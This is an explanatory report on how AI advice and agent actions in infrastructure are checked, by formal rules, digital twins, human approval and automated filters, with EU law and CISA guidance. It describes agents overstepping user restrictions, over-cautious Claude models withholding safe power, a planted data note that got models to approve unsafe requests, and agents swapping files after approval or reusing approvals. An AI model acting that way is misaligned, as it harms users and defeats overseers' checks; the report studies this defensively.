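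*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a solver that checks trackside data against rules at the engineering company CLEARSY. One rule requires balises, the transponders on the track, to be at least five metres apart if they are in the same group. The solver checks every pair and returns OK or a counterexample, which takes about seven seconds for this rule. The solver does not check advice to operators, but a similar one could check a recommended configuration before anyone installs it.

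Lecomte and Germain collected 147 rules from four parts of the official specification. Only 43 can be checked using their model of the track, and they had written 22 of those, along with 60 engineering rules of their own. The excluded rules include 30 about how the train's equipment reacts, which would require simulating that equipment, and 19 about operating procedures. So the method is strong on fixed facts, such as distances, but much weaker on anything that changes as the train moves.

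In a first trial, the researchers applied 42 rules to a track description with deliberate errors. Twenty-eight rules returned OK, seven found planted violations, and seven returned NONE because the data contained nothing they applied to. The NONE verdict would also be useful for checking advice. If a rule forbids restarting the last working copy and the monitoring system does not report how many copies are working, the check cannot determine whether a restart would break the rule, and returning OK would mislead the engineer.

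Claude, a language model, drafted the rules and some of the software, which reduced the effort but added review work. Its mistakes included rules that were broader than the specification. If a wrong rule reaches the solver, errors can pass formal verification, so Lecomte and Germain have specialists review every rule. They defer figures on how long this takes to a later paper.

### Simulation before action

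A simulation can handle actions that nobody has listed in advance because it calculates their effects. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that propose changes to a plant. Two of the researchers also worked on *ADMITBench*. No people followed the agents' suggestions in the test, but the same simulation could test advice before an operator sees it.

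The agent receives a diagnosis and a description of the plant, then proposes new settings. A digital twin, a computer model kept in sync with the plant, simulates the proposal with the fault present. Ordinary rules check the predicted temperatures, levels and valve movements against the plant's limits. If the proposal fails, the agent receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a fixed safety routine takes over.

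One fault was a cooling valve stuck almost closed, similar to the invented reactor case. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, the agent found acceptable settings in all ten runs, after about two corrections on average. With the older GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in four of ten. Most of the other six runs ran out of attempts, and the researchers counted all six as failures even though the safety routine may have kept the plant running. In those runs, the simulation rejected the unsuitable proposals, but its feedback did not lead the weaker model to a good one.

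A second experiment used a small plant that mixes liquids. GPT-4o-mini always switched on every pump and valve that the plan required, and its only errors were switching on extra ones. When the main pump was degraded, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary. A checker that only confirmed that the required steps were present would have approved all of these runs.

The modelling takes considerable work. Vyas and colleagues needed a simulation of each plant and a knowledge graph, a structured description of how equipment, functions, faults and limits relate to one another. They call building the graph a key limitation, since most plants keep this information in drawings, manuals and reports that a program cannot easily use. The twin can test an action only against faults that someone has modelled. If the cooling valve sticks and the feed contains the wrong chemical, a twin that models only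 the stuck valve may approve a setting that makes the reaction worse.

Each run took about 50 seconds, which is fast enough for advice about most slow processes. The tests used simulated plants, and the researchers left the effect of an inaccurate twin to future work.

### When the model of the power grid is wrong

Power grids have good simulators, and several projects use them to check AI proposals. *Grid-Agent* (2025) runs each plan on an isolated copy of the network and checks that it removes the original problem without causing another. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) is closer to an advisory system, because it supports operators in a transmission control room and requires their approval for any action with side effects. The numbers the operator sees come straight from the calculation, so the language model cannot alter them. *PowerAgentBench-SS*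 (2026) tests whether agents back their findings with evidence from a solver.

A checker can accept unsafe actions when its model doesn't match the grid. With a matching model, the checker in *TwinGridShield* (2026) released none of the 421 unsafe actions among 500 proposed on a small test network. But the proposals came from a random generator, not a language model, and the checker used the same rule as the program that had labelled them unsafe, so the result confirms only that the software follows its rule. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports that the checker accepted 30% of the unsafe actions when its model overstated by 20% how much power the lines could carry.

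Xia then studied this weakness directly, on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Operators sometimes limit how much power such installations may export, because too much raises the voltage for nearby customers. In each of 1,654 cases, the checker received a request to let a group of the installations export more. It estimated the present voltages from measurements and records, used a digital twin to predict the rise, and approved the request if the result stayed within 5% of the normal voltage. It had no access to the true state of the grid, which was kept in a separate simulation.

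With accurate data, the checker approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. Two kinds of corruption changed that:

- An attacker falsified the measurements from the solar installations just enough to avoid the usual tests for bad data. The checker approved 95% of the unsafe requests.
- The records placed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the separate conductors that carry the power. Nobody had attacked anything, but the checker approved 42% of the unsafe requests.

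In both cases, the proposal and the check used the same wrong picture, so their agreement proved nothing.

A stricter limit was an expensive remedy. Keeping an extra 0.5% below the limit rejected 51% of the safe requests, and the checker still approved 71% of the unsafe ones under attack. Xia got much better results by adding readings from customers' electricity meters, which reach the operator by a different route. The new check was

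measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit.

For example, suppose the limit is 1.050 times the normal voltage and the requested action is predicted to raise the voltage by 0.012. If falsified data puts the present voltage at 1.034, the checker calculates 1.046 and approves the request. If the checker instead uses a meter reading of 1.043, it calculates 1.055 and rejects the request.

When the checker used four meter readings and a small trial of the change before the full one, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests under attack and 12% when the phase records were wrong. It also rejected 22% of the safe requests, although all of these were within 1% of the limit. The on-demand readings take minutes. The phase errors were harder to catch because the checker identified each meter's phase from the same wrong records that the twin used.

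How the checker used the readings mattered as much as having them. When Xia fed the same four readings into the general estimate of the grid's state, the false measurements mostly outweighed them. With both versions set to produce similar numbers of false rejections, this one approved 32% of the unsafe requests, while the direct comparison approved 8%. Attackers who knew the design got more unsafe requests past both versions, including 20% past the direct comparison even after Xia had fixed one weakness in it.

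The usual tests sometimes detect that the records are wrong. When a switch was in a different position from the one on record, the checker approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one until someone corrected the record. During an emergency, those rejections could block the action the grid needs.

Xia also had three current Claude models decide on the requests without a human operator, with the meters available as a tool. The models checked the meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to, and under attack none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. They were cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power that was safe to release. When the data contained a note claiming that no verification was necessary, two of the three models approved a total of three unsafe requests.

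In another test, two of the models could choose to call the full checker. They did so in at least 93% of cases, and requiring them to call it did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations were requests that the checker had wrongly approved, mostly because of the phase records.

A precondition check can repeat the assistant's error if both rely on the same source. For example, if both read the primary database's status from one monitoring page, and that page stopped updating when the primary failed, both will report that the primary is healthy. A test write sent directly to the primary avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the page.

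## How reliable is human approval, and what do regulators expect of it?

Human approval is a named person's decision that a recommendation may go ahead. It protects the system only if that person has time to check the advice, understands the system, has evidence that did not come from the assistant, and is free to refuse. An approver who relies on the same source as the assistant can repeat the assistant's error.

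Suppose an engineer is on call alone at three in the morning. An online shop's database has stopped accepting orders because its disk is full, and an AI assistant recommends emptying pg_xlog.

The engineer probably has time to read the advice but not to investigate it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers who saw a full record of an AI agent's work took a median of 39 seconds to decide. If the outage costs $1,000 a minute, a 39-second review costs about $650, much less than losing the database would. Finding out why the log keeps growing might take twenty minutes, and a tired engineer may well skip it.

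Competence is harder to arrange at night. The engineer on call may look after web servers and know little about PostgreSQL. Regular use of an assistant can make this worse. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. (Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.)

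Independent evidence is easier to get. CISA recommends training plant staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. Similarly, an operator with the full disk can read in the PostgreSQL manual what the directory holds and run a direct query to see whether the backup job is failing. Both checks take a few minutes and are available at any hour.

An engineer who refuses the advice also needs an alternative. If no expert answers the phone and the shop stays down, the engineer has no practical way to refuse. A company can make refusal practical by naming an expert who will answer at night and by approving a stopgap in advance, such as adding disk space.

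### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias predates language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it with non-AI systems in settings such as aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that researchers distinguish. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as advice to delete the log. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, such as the failing backup job.

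In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automation bias from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that they attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. On that account, even a conscientious engineer is at risk when watching five screens during an outage. Language models may add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice more believable.

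*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how AI advice both helped and harmed medical experts' judgements. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI system 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

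The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of the 560 assessments. The experts must have followed a higher share of the wrong advice, because the 560 include cases in which the AI system was right. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the experts' errors larger. If operators behave similarly, an engineer in a hurry might accept bad advice no more often than usual but make a bigger mistake when accepting it.

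People often reject bad advice, but they also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and US Military Academy cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Training that only makes engineers more suspicious could therefore prolong outages.

Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in another four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine had recruited people from Amazon's crowd-work platform, who had no stake in the answers and had an incentive to finish quickly. An on-call engineer has a stake in the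 answer but may be tired and working outside their speciality.

No published experiment seems to have tested how engineers respond to a language model's advice during an outage. The nearest evidence comes from people who approve or refuse AI agents' actions.

### How often people stop an agent's bad requests

Three studies from 2026 tested how many bad requests reviewers would stop. Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent handling office tasks. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Different groups saw different amounts of information.

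*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group set rules in advance, such as "never delete" or "ask me before spending money". A model reviewed the actions for the third group.

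Anthropic published the largest test of human approval in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study and approved or refused an AI agent's commands as they worked. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused it 143 times.

| Study | Bad requests shown to each person | Share stopped |
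|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most helpful display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |

Yan's 60% follows from the published counts and the difference between the groups.

The 13.6% figure in Anthropic's test may be low partly because bad requests were rare. The testers had seen only routine requests beforehand, whereas people who see a bad request every few minutes have reason to stay alert. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Destructive advice is probably rare in daily operations too, so the 13.6% may be a better warning for a control room than the higher figures from the other studies. However, the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and displays,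 so the table cannot isolate the effect of rarity.

Real operators would probably do better than Anthropic's testers, who were not working on their own projects and faced no consequences for wrongly approving a command. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in a post announcing that an automatic classifier would replace most permission prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

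In Yan's study, the group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Its members had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. People can therefore write a sensible rule and still approve the action the rule was meant to make them check. Because the groups differed in several ways, the result does not show that fewer prompts make people less careful.

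### Does a 97% approval rate show carelessness?

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. The company thinks many users approve by reflex, which its engineers attribute to "approval fatigue". The percentage alone cannot show this, because most requests may deserve approval.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses all five, along with 25 harmless requests that looked odd. A careless reviewer refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all five dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

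Other figures support Anthropic's interpretation more strongly. Users do push back on some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they noticed a danger. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, so users get no requests to review while the prompts are off.

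Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another model graded the harm.

An organisation can test its own reviewers by occasionally planting a recommendation it knows is destructive, making sure nobody can carry it out, and recording whether the reviewer stops it. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers stop 15 of 30 planted recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 33% to 67%, which is still narrow enough to distinguish them from reviewers who stop one in seven.

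Despite these results, Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is reasonable if people examine a few important decisions more carefully than a stream of routine ones. People reject plans and prompts at different rates, which suggests that they might, but the planted-command test did not measure whether they do.

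### Showing the target and the effect

Reviewers need to see what an action will do, but the command often does not show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

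Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from better displays. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse it.

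Each of the four displays went to 20 people, who judged 120 unsafe and 120 harmless requests between them.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The description and the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
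| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last display connected the existing facts, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," but added no new ones. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

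With the two fuller displays, reviewers took about twice as long as with the short description, had to work harder, and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a step that could destroy a database, but less so for each of 200 routine commands a day.

An incomplete statement of the consequence can also mislead. The volunteers saw correct statements, but in practice software would have to work them out. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the other 13, a reviewer would have seen nothing wrong on the screen. The software distinguishes "no violation" from "not enough evidence" so that a gap in its records does not look like a clean result.

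These results are about agents' requests, but the same kind of display could accompany written advice. Next to `rm -rf pg_xlog/*`, the engineer could see the warning "This deletes the write-ahead log of the shop's live database. No copy exists. The database may not start again." A program would have to get these facts from the server and the PostgreSQL manual, because an assistant that misidentifies the files as old logs would describe the consequence wrongly.

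*Trusting the Tool* reports that an assistant's explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when they make the answer easy to check. A paragraph on why old logs waste space would make the bad advice more convincing, while a link to the manual's page on pg_xlog would expose the error. But in an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong.

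### Deciding first, and asking a second person

Asking people to decide before they see the AI system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, but it does not eliminate the problem. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still changed 38 correct judgements to wrong ones.

None of this work tested operators, and engineers often ask an assistant because they have no diagnosis. Before reading the answer, they could still write down what must be preserved. Writing "No orders may be lost" takes five seconds and gives them something to compare with the advice.

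A second reviewer is a common precaution for irreversible steps, but none of the experiments above tested one. If each reviewer independently stops a share r of the bad recommendations, two reviewers stop

1 − (1 − r)².

If each reviewer independently stops 13.6% of destructive recommendations, as in Anthropic's test, two reviewers would stop about 25%. If each stops 60%, two would stop 84%. A second reviewer therefore adds little if both approve by reflex.

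Reviewers' errors are also unlikely to be independent. In Anthropic's test, the testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Two engineers could likewise make the same error, and the second may check less carefully after seeing the first one's approval. It would be better for the second engineer to check a different source and decide before learning what the first decided.

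Requiring two careful reviews of every recommendation would take too much time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described watching an agent more or less closely depending on the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, the time available and their fatigue. They also cared about whether they could undo an action. Reversibility is therefore a natural way to decide which recommendations need a second reviewer, provided that someone has tested the procedure for undoing the action.

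### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes two relevant binding duties. The European Commission's draft guidelines and the guidance from CISA and its partners are advisory.

| Text | Binding? | Date | Does it cover a tool that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Yes | Applies from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Only if the tool is a high-risk system |
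| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Yes | In force since 2 February 2025, amended in July 2026 | Yes |
| Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems | No | Draft of May 2026 | They help to decide whether the tool is high-risk |
| Guidance by CISA and partner agencies | No | 3 December 2025 | Yes, in operational technology |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what those people must be able to do:

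- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14's item on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, so a developer is not exempt from the article just because a person makes the final decision.

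Another reason it will not cover most advisers is that they are not high-risk. For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating certain services. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists these services as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The 2026 amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

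Under these rules, an assistant that advises a gas network's operators on pressure alarms could well be high-risk, because wrong advice could lead to an explosion. One that helps the same company speed up its billing database almost certainly isn't. A general assistant that engineers use for both tasks is harder to classify.

The Commission's draft guidelines do not fully settle which AI advisers are high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft, an AI system for critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes merely informative functions. A display of pipe pressures would therefore seem not to qualify. The draft also narrows an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. According to Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation is not merely preparatory.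 An assistant that advises closing a valve might therefore be high-risk even if one that only summarises the readings is not. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The amendment also postponed the duties. Article 14 will apply to high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to those that are high-risk because of EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An adviser installed in 2026 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

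Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum time for a review and no share of bad recommendations that reviewers must stop. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. Planted test items would provide one measure of effectiveness, but Article 14 does not require them.

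The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. When an engineer works alone at night, for example, the developer can add a warning about the bias to the screen, but only the employer can put a second person on the shift.

Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. It has no such rule for an irreversible step in a power station or data centre.

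The duty on AI literacy is broader but weaker. Companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account their training and the setting. This duty already applies to AI advisers, whether or not they are high-risk. Under the amended Article, companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy, so a short course on automation bias might satisfy the duty even if reviewers still miss most bad advice.

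### Guidance for industrial operators

CISA published more practical guidance on 3 December 2025 with partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following the guidance is voluntary.

It explicitly covers AI systems that only make recommendations. It suggests putting their recommendations through the organisation's existing change management process, in which staff record, review and approve a change before anyone makes it. Companies often shorten this process in an emergency, so they would need to decide in advance which checks must remain.

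Several other suggestions bear directly on approval:

- Operators should know how often the AI system raises false alarms compared with true ones.
- Logs should identify the AI system separately from any human user. For an adviser, that would mean recording the recommendation as well as the engineer's command.
- AI vendors should tell customers when they discover signs that a system can give improper advice.
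- Staff should know what to do when the AI output is invalid, and the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The firmest guidance, from CISA, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can give operators false information. A plant could still use a model as an adviser and follow this guidance, because an adviser formally makes no decisions. But if operators accept nearly every recommendation without an independent check, the model is making the safety decisions in practice.

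## Should the check come before or after human approval?

For actions that are hard to undo, an organisation needs automatic checks both before and after human approval, because each catches mistakes that the other cannot. A check before approval can reject a recommendation to wipe the wrong server before anyone reads it. If the assistant names the right server but the engineer pastes the command into the wrong window, only a check after approval can prevent the damage.

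An AI adviser that only produces text does not execute anything, so a check after human approval has to sit between the operator and the system, for example in a bastion host, a deployment tool or a plant controller. Nearly all the tests described below used AI agents instead, and software can intercept an agent's commands directly.

### Four places for a check

| Place | What the check can use | What it misses |
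|---|---|---|
| Before the person sees the advice | The whole answer and the question behind it | Later edits, partial copying, the wrong window, changes in the system |
| Beside the advice, as a warning | The same text, plus facts that software looks up about the target | The same later changes, and any danger the reader dismisses |
| After approval, at the point of execution | The exact command, the account, the target and the present state | The reason for the action, advice to wait, and changes made by another route |
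| Inside the target system | Every operation that reaches the system, whoever sent it | Effects on other systems, and operations that no rule covers |

Screening advice before anyone reads it saves attention and prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one sees. An engineer who reads that "old logs" have filled the disk may reject the proposed deletion and still spend ten minutes looking for other logs to delete. However, a filter can hide a correct but drastic fix, such as reinstalling a server that an attacker controls, and the engineer may never know it was hidden.

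A warning keeps the advice in view, so an engineer who knows that the server is compromised can still act on it. But people dismiss warnings. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 on-screen alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. It also notes that many alerts in ordering systems are clinically irrelevant, so overriding them can be the right decision, but someone who dismisses most warnings may also dismiss one that matters.

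A check at the point of execution examines what the operator is about to do, which may differ from what the adviser recommended. If the advice is to copy a table and then delete it, a hurried engineer may paste only the second line. The engineer may also change a file path, or run the command an hour later, after the server it names has become the main one. A late check can catch all of these. It cannot catch bad advice to wait or to turn a valve by hand, because neither involves a command.

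The last place to put a check is the target system. Examples include Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes and a database account without permission to drop tables. These limits apply however the command arrives, even if it comes from a script that nobody connects with an AI assistant. They are also crude, since an account that is allowed to delete some rows can usually delete all of them.

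### What a late check adds

A check that runs after human approval should confirm that the action is the one the person approved. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that places separate programs for planning, approval, execution and auditing between an AI agent and the operating system. Each approval applies to the exact bytes of the file that will run and can be used only once.

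Jing added both conditions after tests showed they were missing. The first version checked only the description of the intended action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. A later fault let agents reuse approvals. The system blocked 77.8% of such attempts before approvals became single-use, and all of them afterwards.

The full test had 313 cases, many of them deliberate attacks. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no controls and 7.7% of the time with the complete system. Without the sandbox enforced by the operating system, 30.8% succeeded. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

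An exact-match rule for written advice would stop the engineer who pasted only one of two lines. It would also stop an engineer who corrected a typo, who would then need a new approval. That seems reasonable for a deletion, but not for a command that only displays a server's status.

Even the exact command may not reveal its effect. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and recompiles the program, but a separate file, the Makefile, defines what "clean" deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the command deletes the source code and its history.

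The detector Caper runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. It first saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment for running software, then runs the command and records changed files, attempted network connections and any passwords read. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

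Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including CARE. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. The researchers designed these tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses, but Caper also did best on 682 tasks from SABER, another group's benchmark. Harm occurred in 6.7% of those tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the other systems.

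An operations team could use the same idea before approval by running a recommended deletion on a restored copy of the database, which would show the reviewer how many rows it removes. The team would need an accurate copy, though, and restoring a snapshot cannot recall a sent email or cool an overheated pump. Similarly, Caper disables outside network access because restoring a container does not undo effects elsewhere. The live database can also change between the trial and the real command, so the late check is still needed.

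### What an early check saves

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies that run agents to put automated review before human review, so that the automated review filters out policy violations and people spend their time on ambiguous cases. It divides actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility: those that proceed without human involvement, those that proceed while an operator is notified, and those that wait for approval. For an AI adviser, the first tier would mean showing the advice without further review.

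A second page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, covers which check should make the final decision. If the language model judging a request reads the same untrusted content as the request, an attacker's text could cause it to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS therefore recommends that deterministic rules, which always give the same result for the same input, take precedence over the model. The model's assessment is an optional input that the rules check again.

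Honest mistakes also justify this ranking, because an outdated runbook can mislead both the adviser and the model that checks it. One way to apply the guidance is to let a model raise the risk level that the rules assign but never lower it. Liu and colleagues found that letting CARE's judge overrule its static rules increased the share of attack commands that succeeded.

However, deterministic rules catch only what someone thought to write down, and the simple list in CARE's main test caught just 17% of dangerous commands. The AWS guidance is therefore better read as a ranking of authority than as a reason to do without a model.

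Rules can also conflict. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the system applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends whatever remains to a person. Suppose one rule permits deleting temporary files and another forbids all deletions on the live database server. The system would block the deletion of a temporary file on that server because it applies the prohibition first.

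AWS gives no measurements to support its order, but reviewer fatigue is the main argument for it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

If C is 25, reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews. Turan applied this formula to 125 agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. Of these actions, 83 were dangerous.

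| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in all three cases. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and it is not a finding about real people. Under the same formula, a reviewer who could make 125 careful decisions would catch everything. Filtering may therefore save little of the reviewer's attention in a control room that receives ten recommendations a day, but it could save a lot at a cloud company that receives thousands.

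### A filter and a reviewer in numbers

A filter can make a system less safe if people rely on it too much. Let h be the share of destructive advice that reviewers catch without a filter, r the filter's recall, and k the share of the remainder that reviewers catch once the filter is in place. If the filter withholds everything it flags, the total caught is

r + (1 − r)k.

The filter helps when this exceeds h, which rearranges to

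k > (h − r) / (1 − r).

Assume that reviewers alone catch 70%. This figure is an assumption, and people did much worse than that in some tests. A filter with 17% recall, like the simple list, helps only if

k > (0.70 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.53 / 0.83 ≈ 64%.

For a filter with 76% recall, like CARE in its main test, the right-hand side is (0.70 − 0.76) / 0.24, which is negative, so the filter helps even if reviewers catch none of the destructive recommendations it misses. The table shows how many of 100 destructive recommendations the filter and reviewers would catch together, compared with 70 for reviewers alone.

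| Filter recall | Reviewers catch 70% of the remainder | 60% | 40% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 75 | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| 76% | 93 | 90 | 86 | 76 |

The items left for reviewers will often be harder to judge, because the filter removes the most obvious cases, but that alone cannot reduce the total number caught. Suppose the weak filter catches 17 items, all of which the reviewers would have caught anyway. If the reviewers work as before, they catch 53 of the other 83, or 64%, and the total is still 70. The total falls below 70 only if the filter makes the reviewers less careful or less skilled.

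*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that clinicians who over-trust a high-scoring AI system will not challenge its unflagged omissions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that better automated checking reduces the value of human checking skill, so people have less reason to maintain it. The paper suggests that this could apply to the review of AI-produced research, but does not measure it there.

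An organisation can estimate k by planting destructive recommendations that the filter is known to miss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cautions that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

The answer also depends on both starting figures. CARE's recall fell to 54% on unfamiliar attack code, and a filter with that recall would help only if reviewers caught more than about 35% of what it missed. But Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the 17% filter would improve on that even if reviewers then caught nothing.

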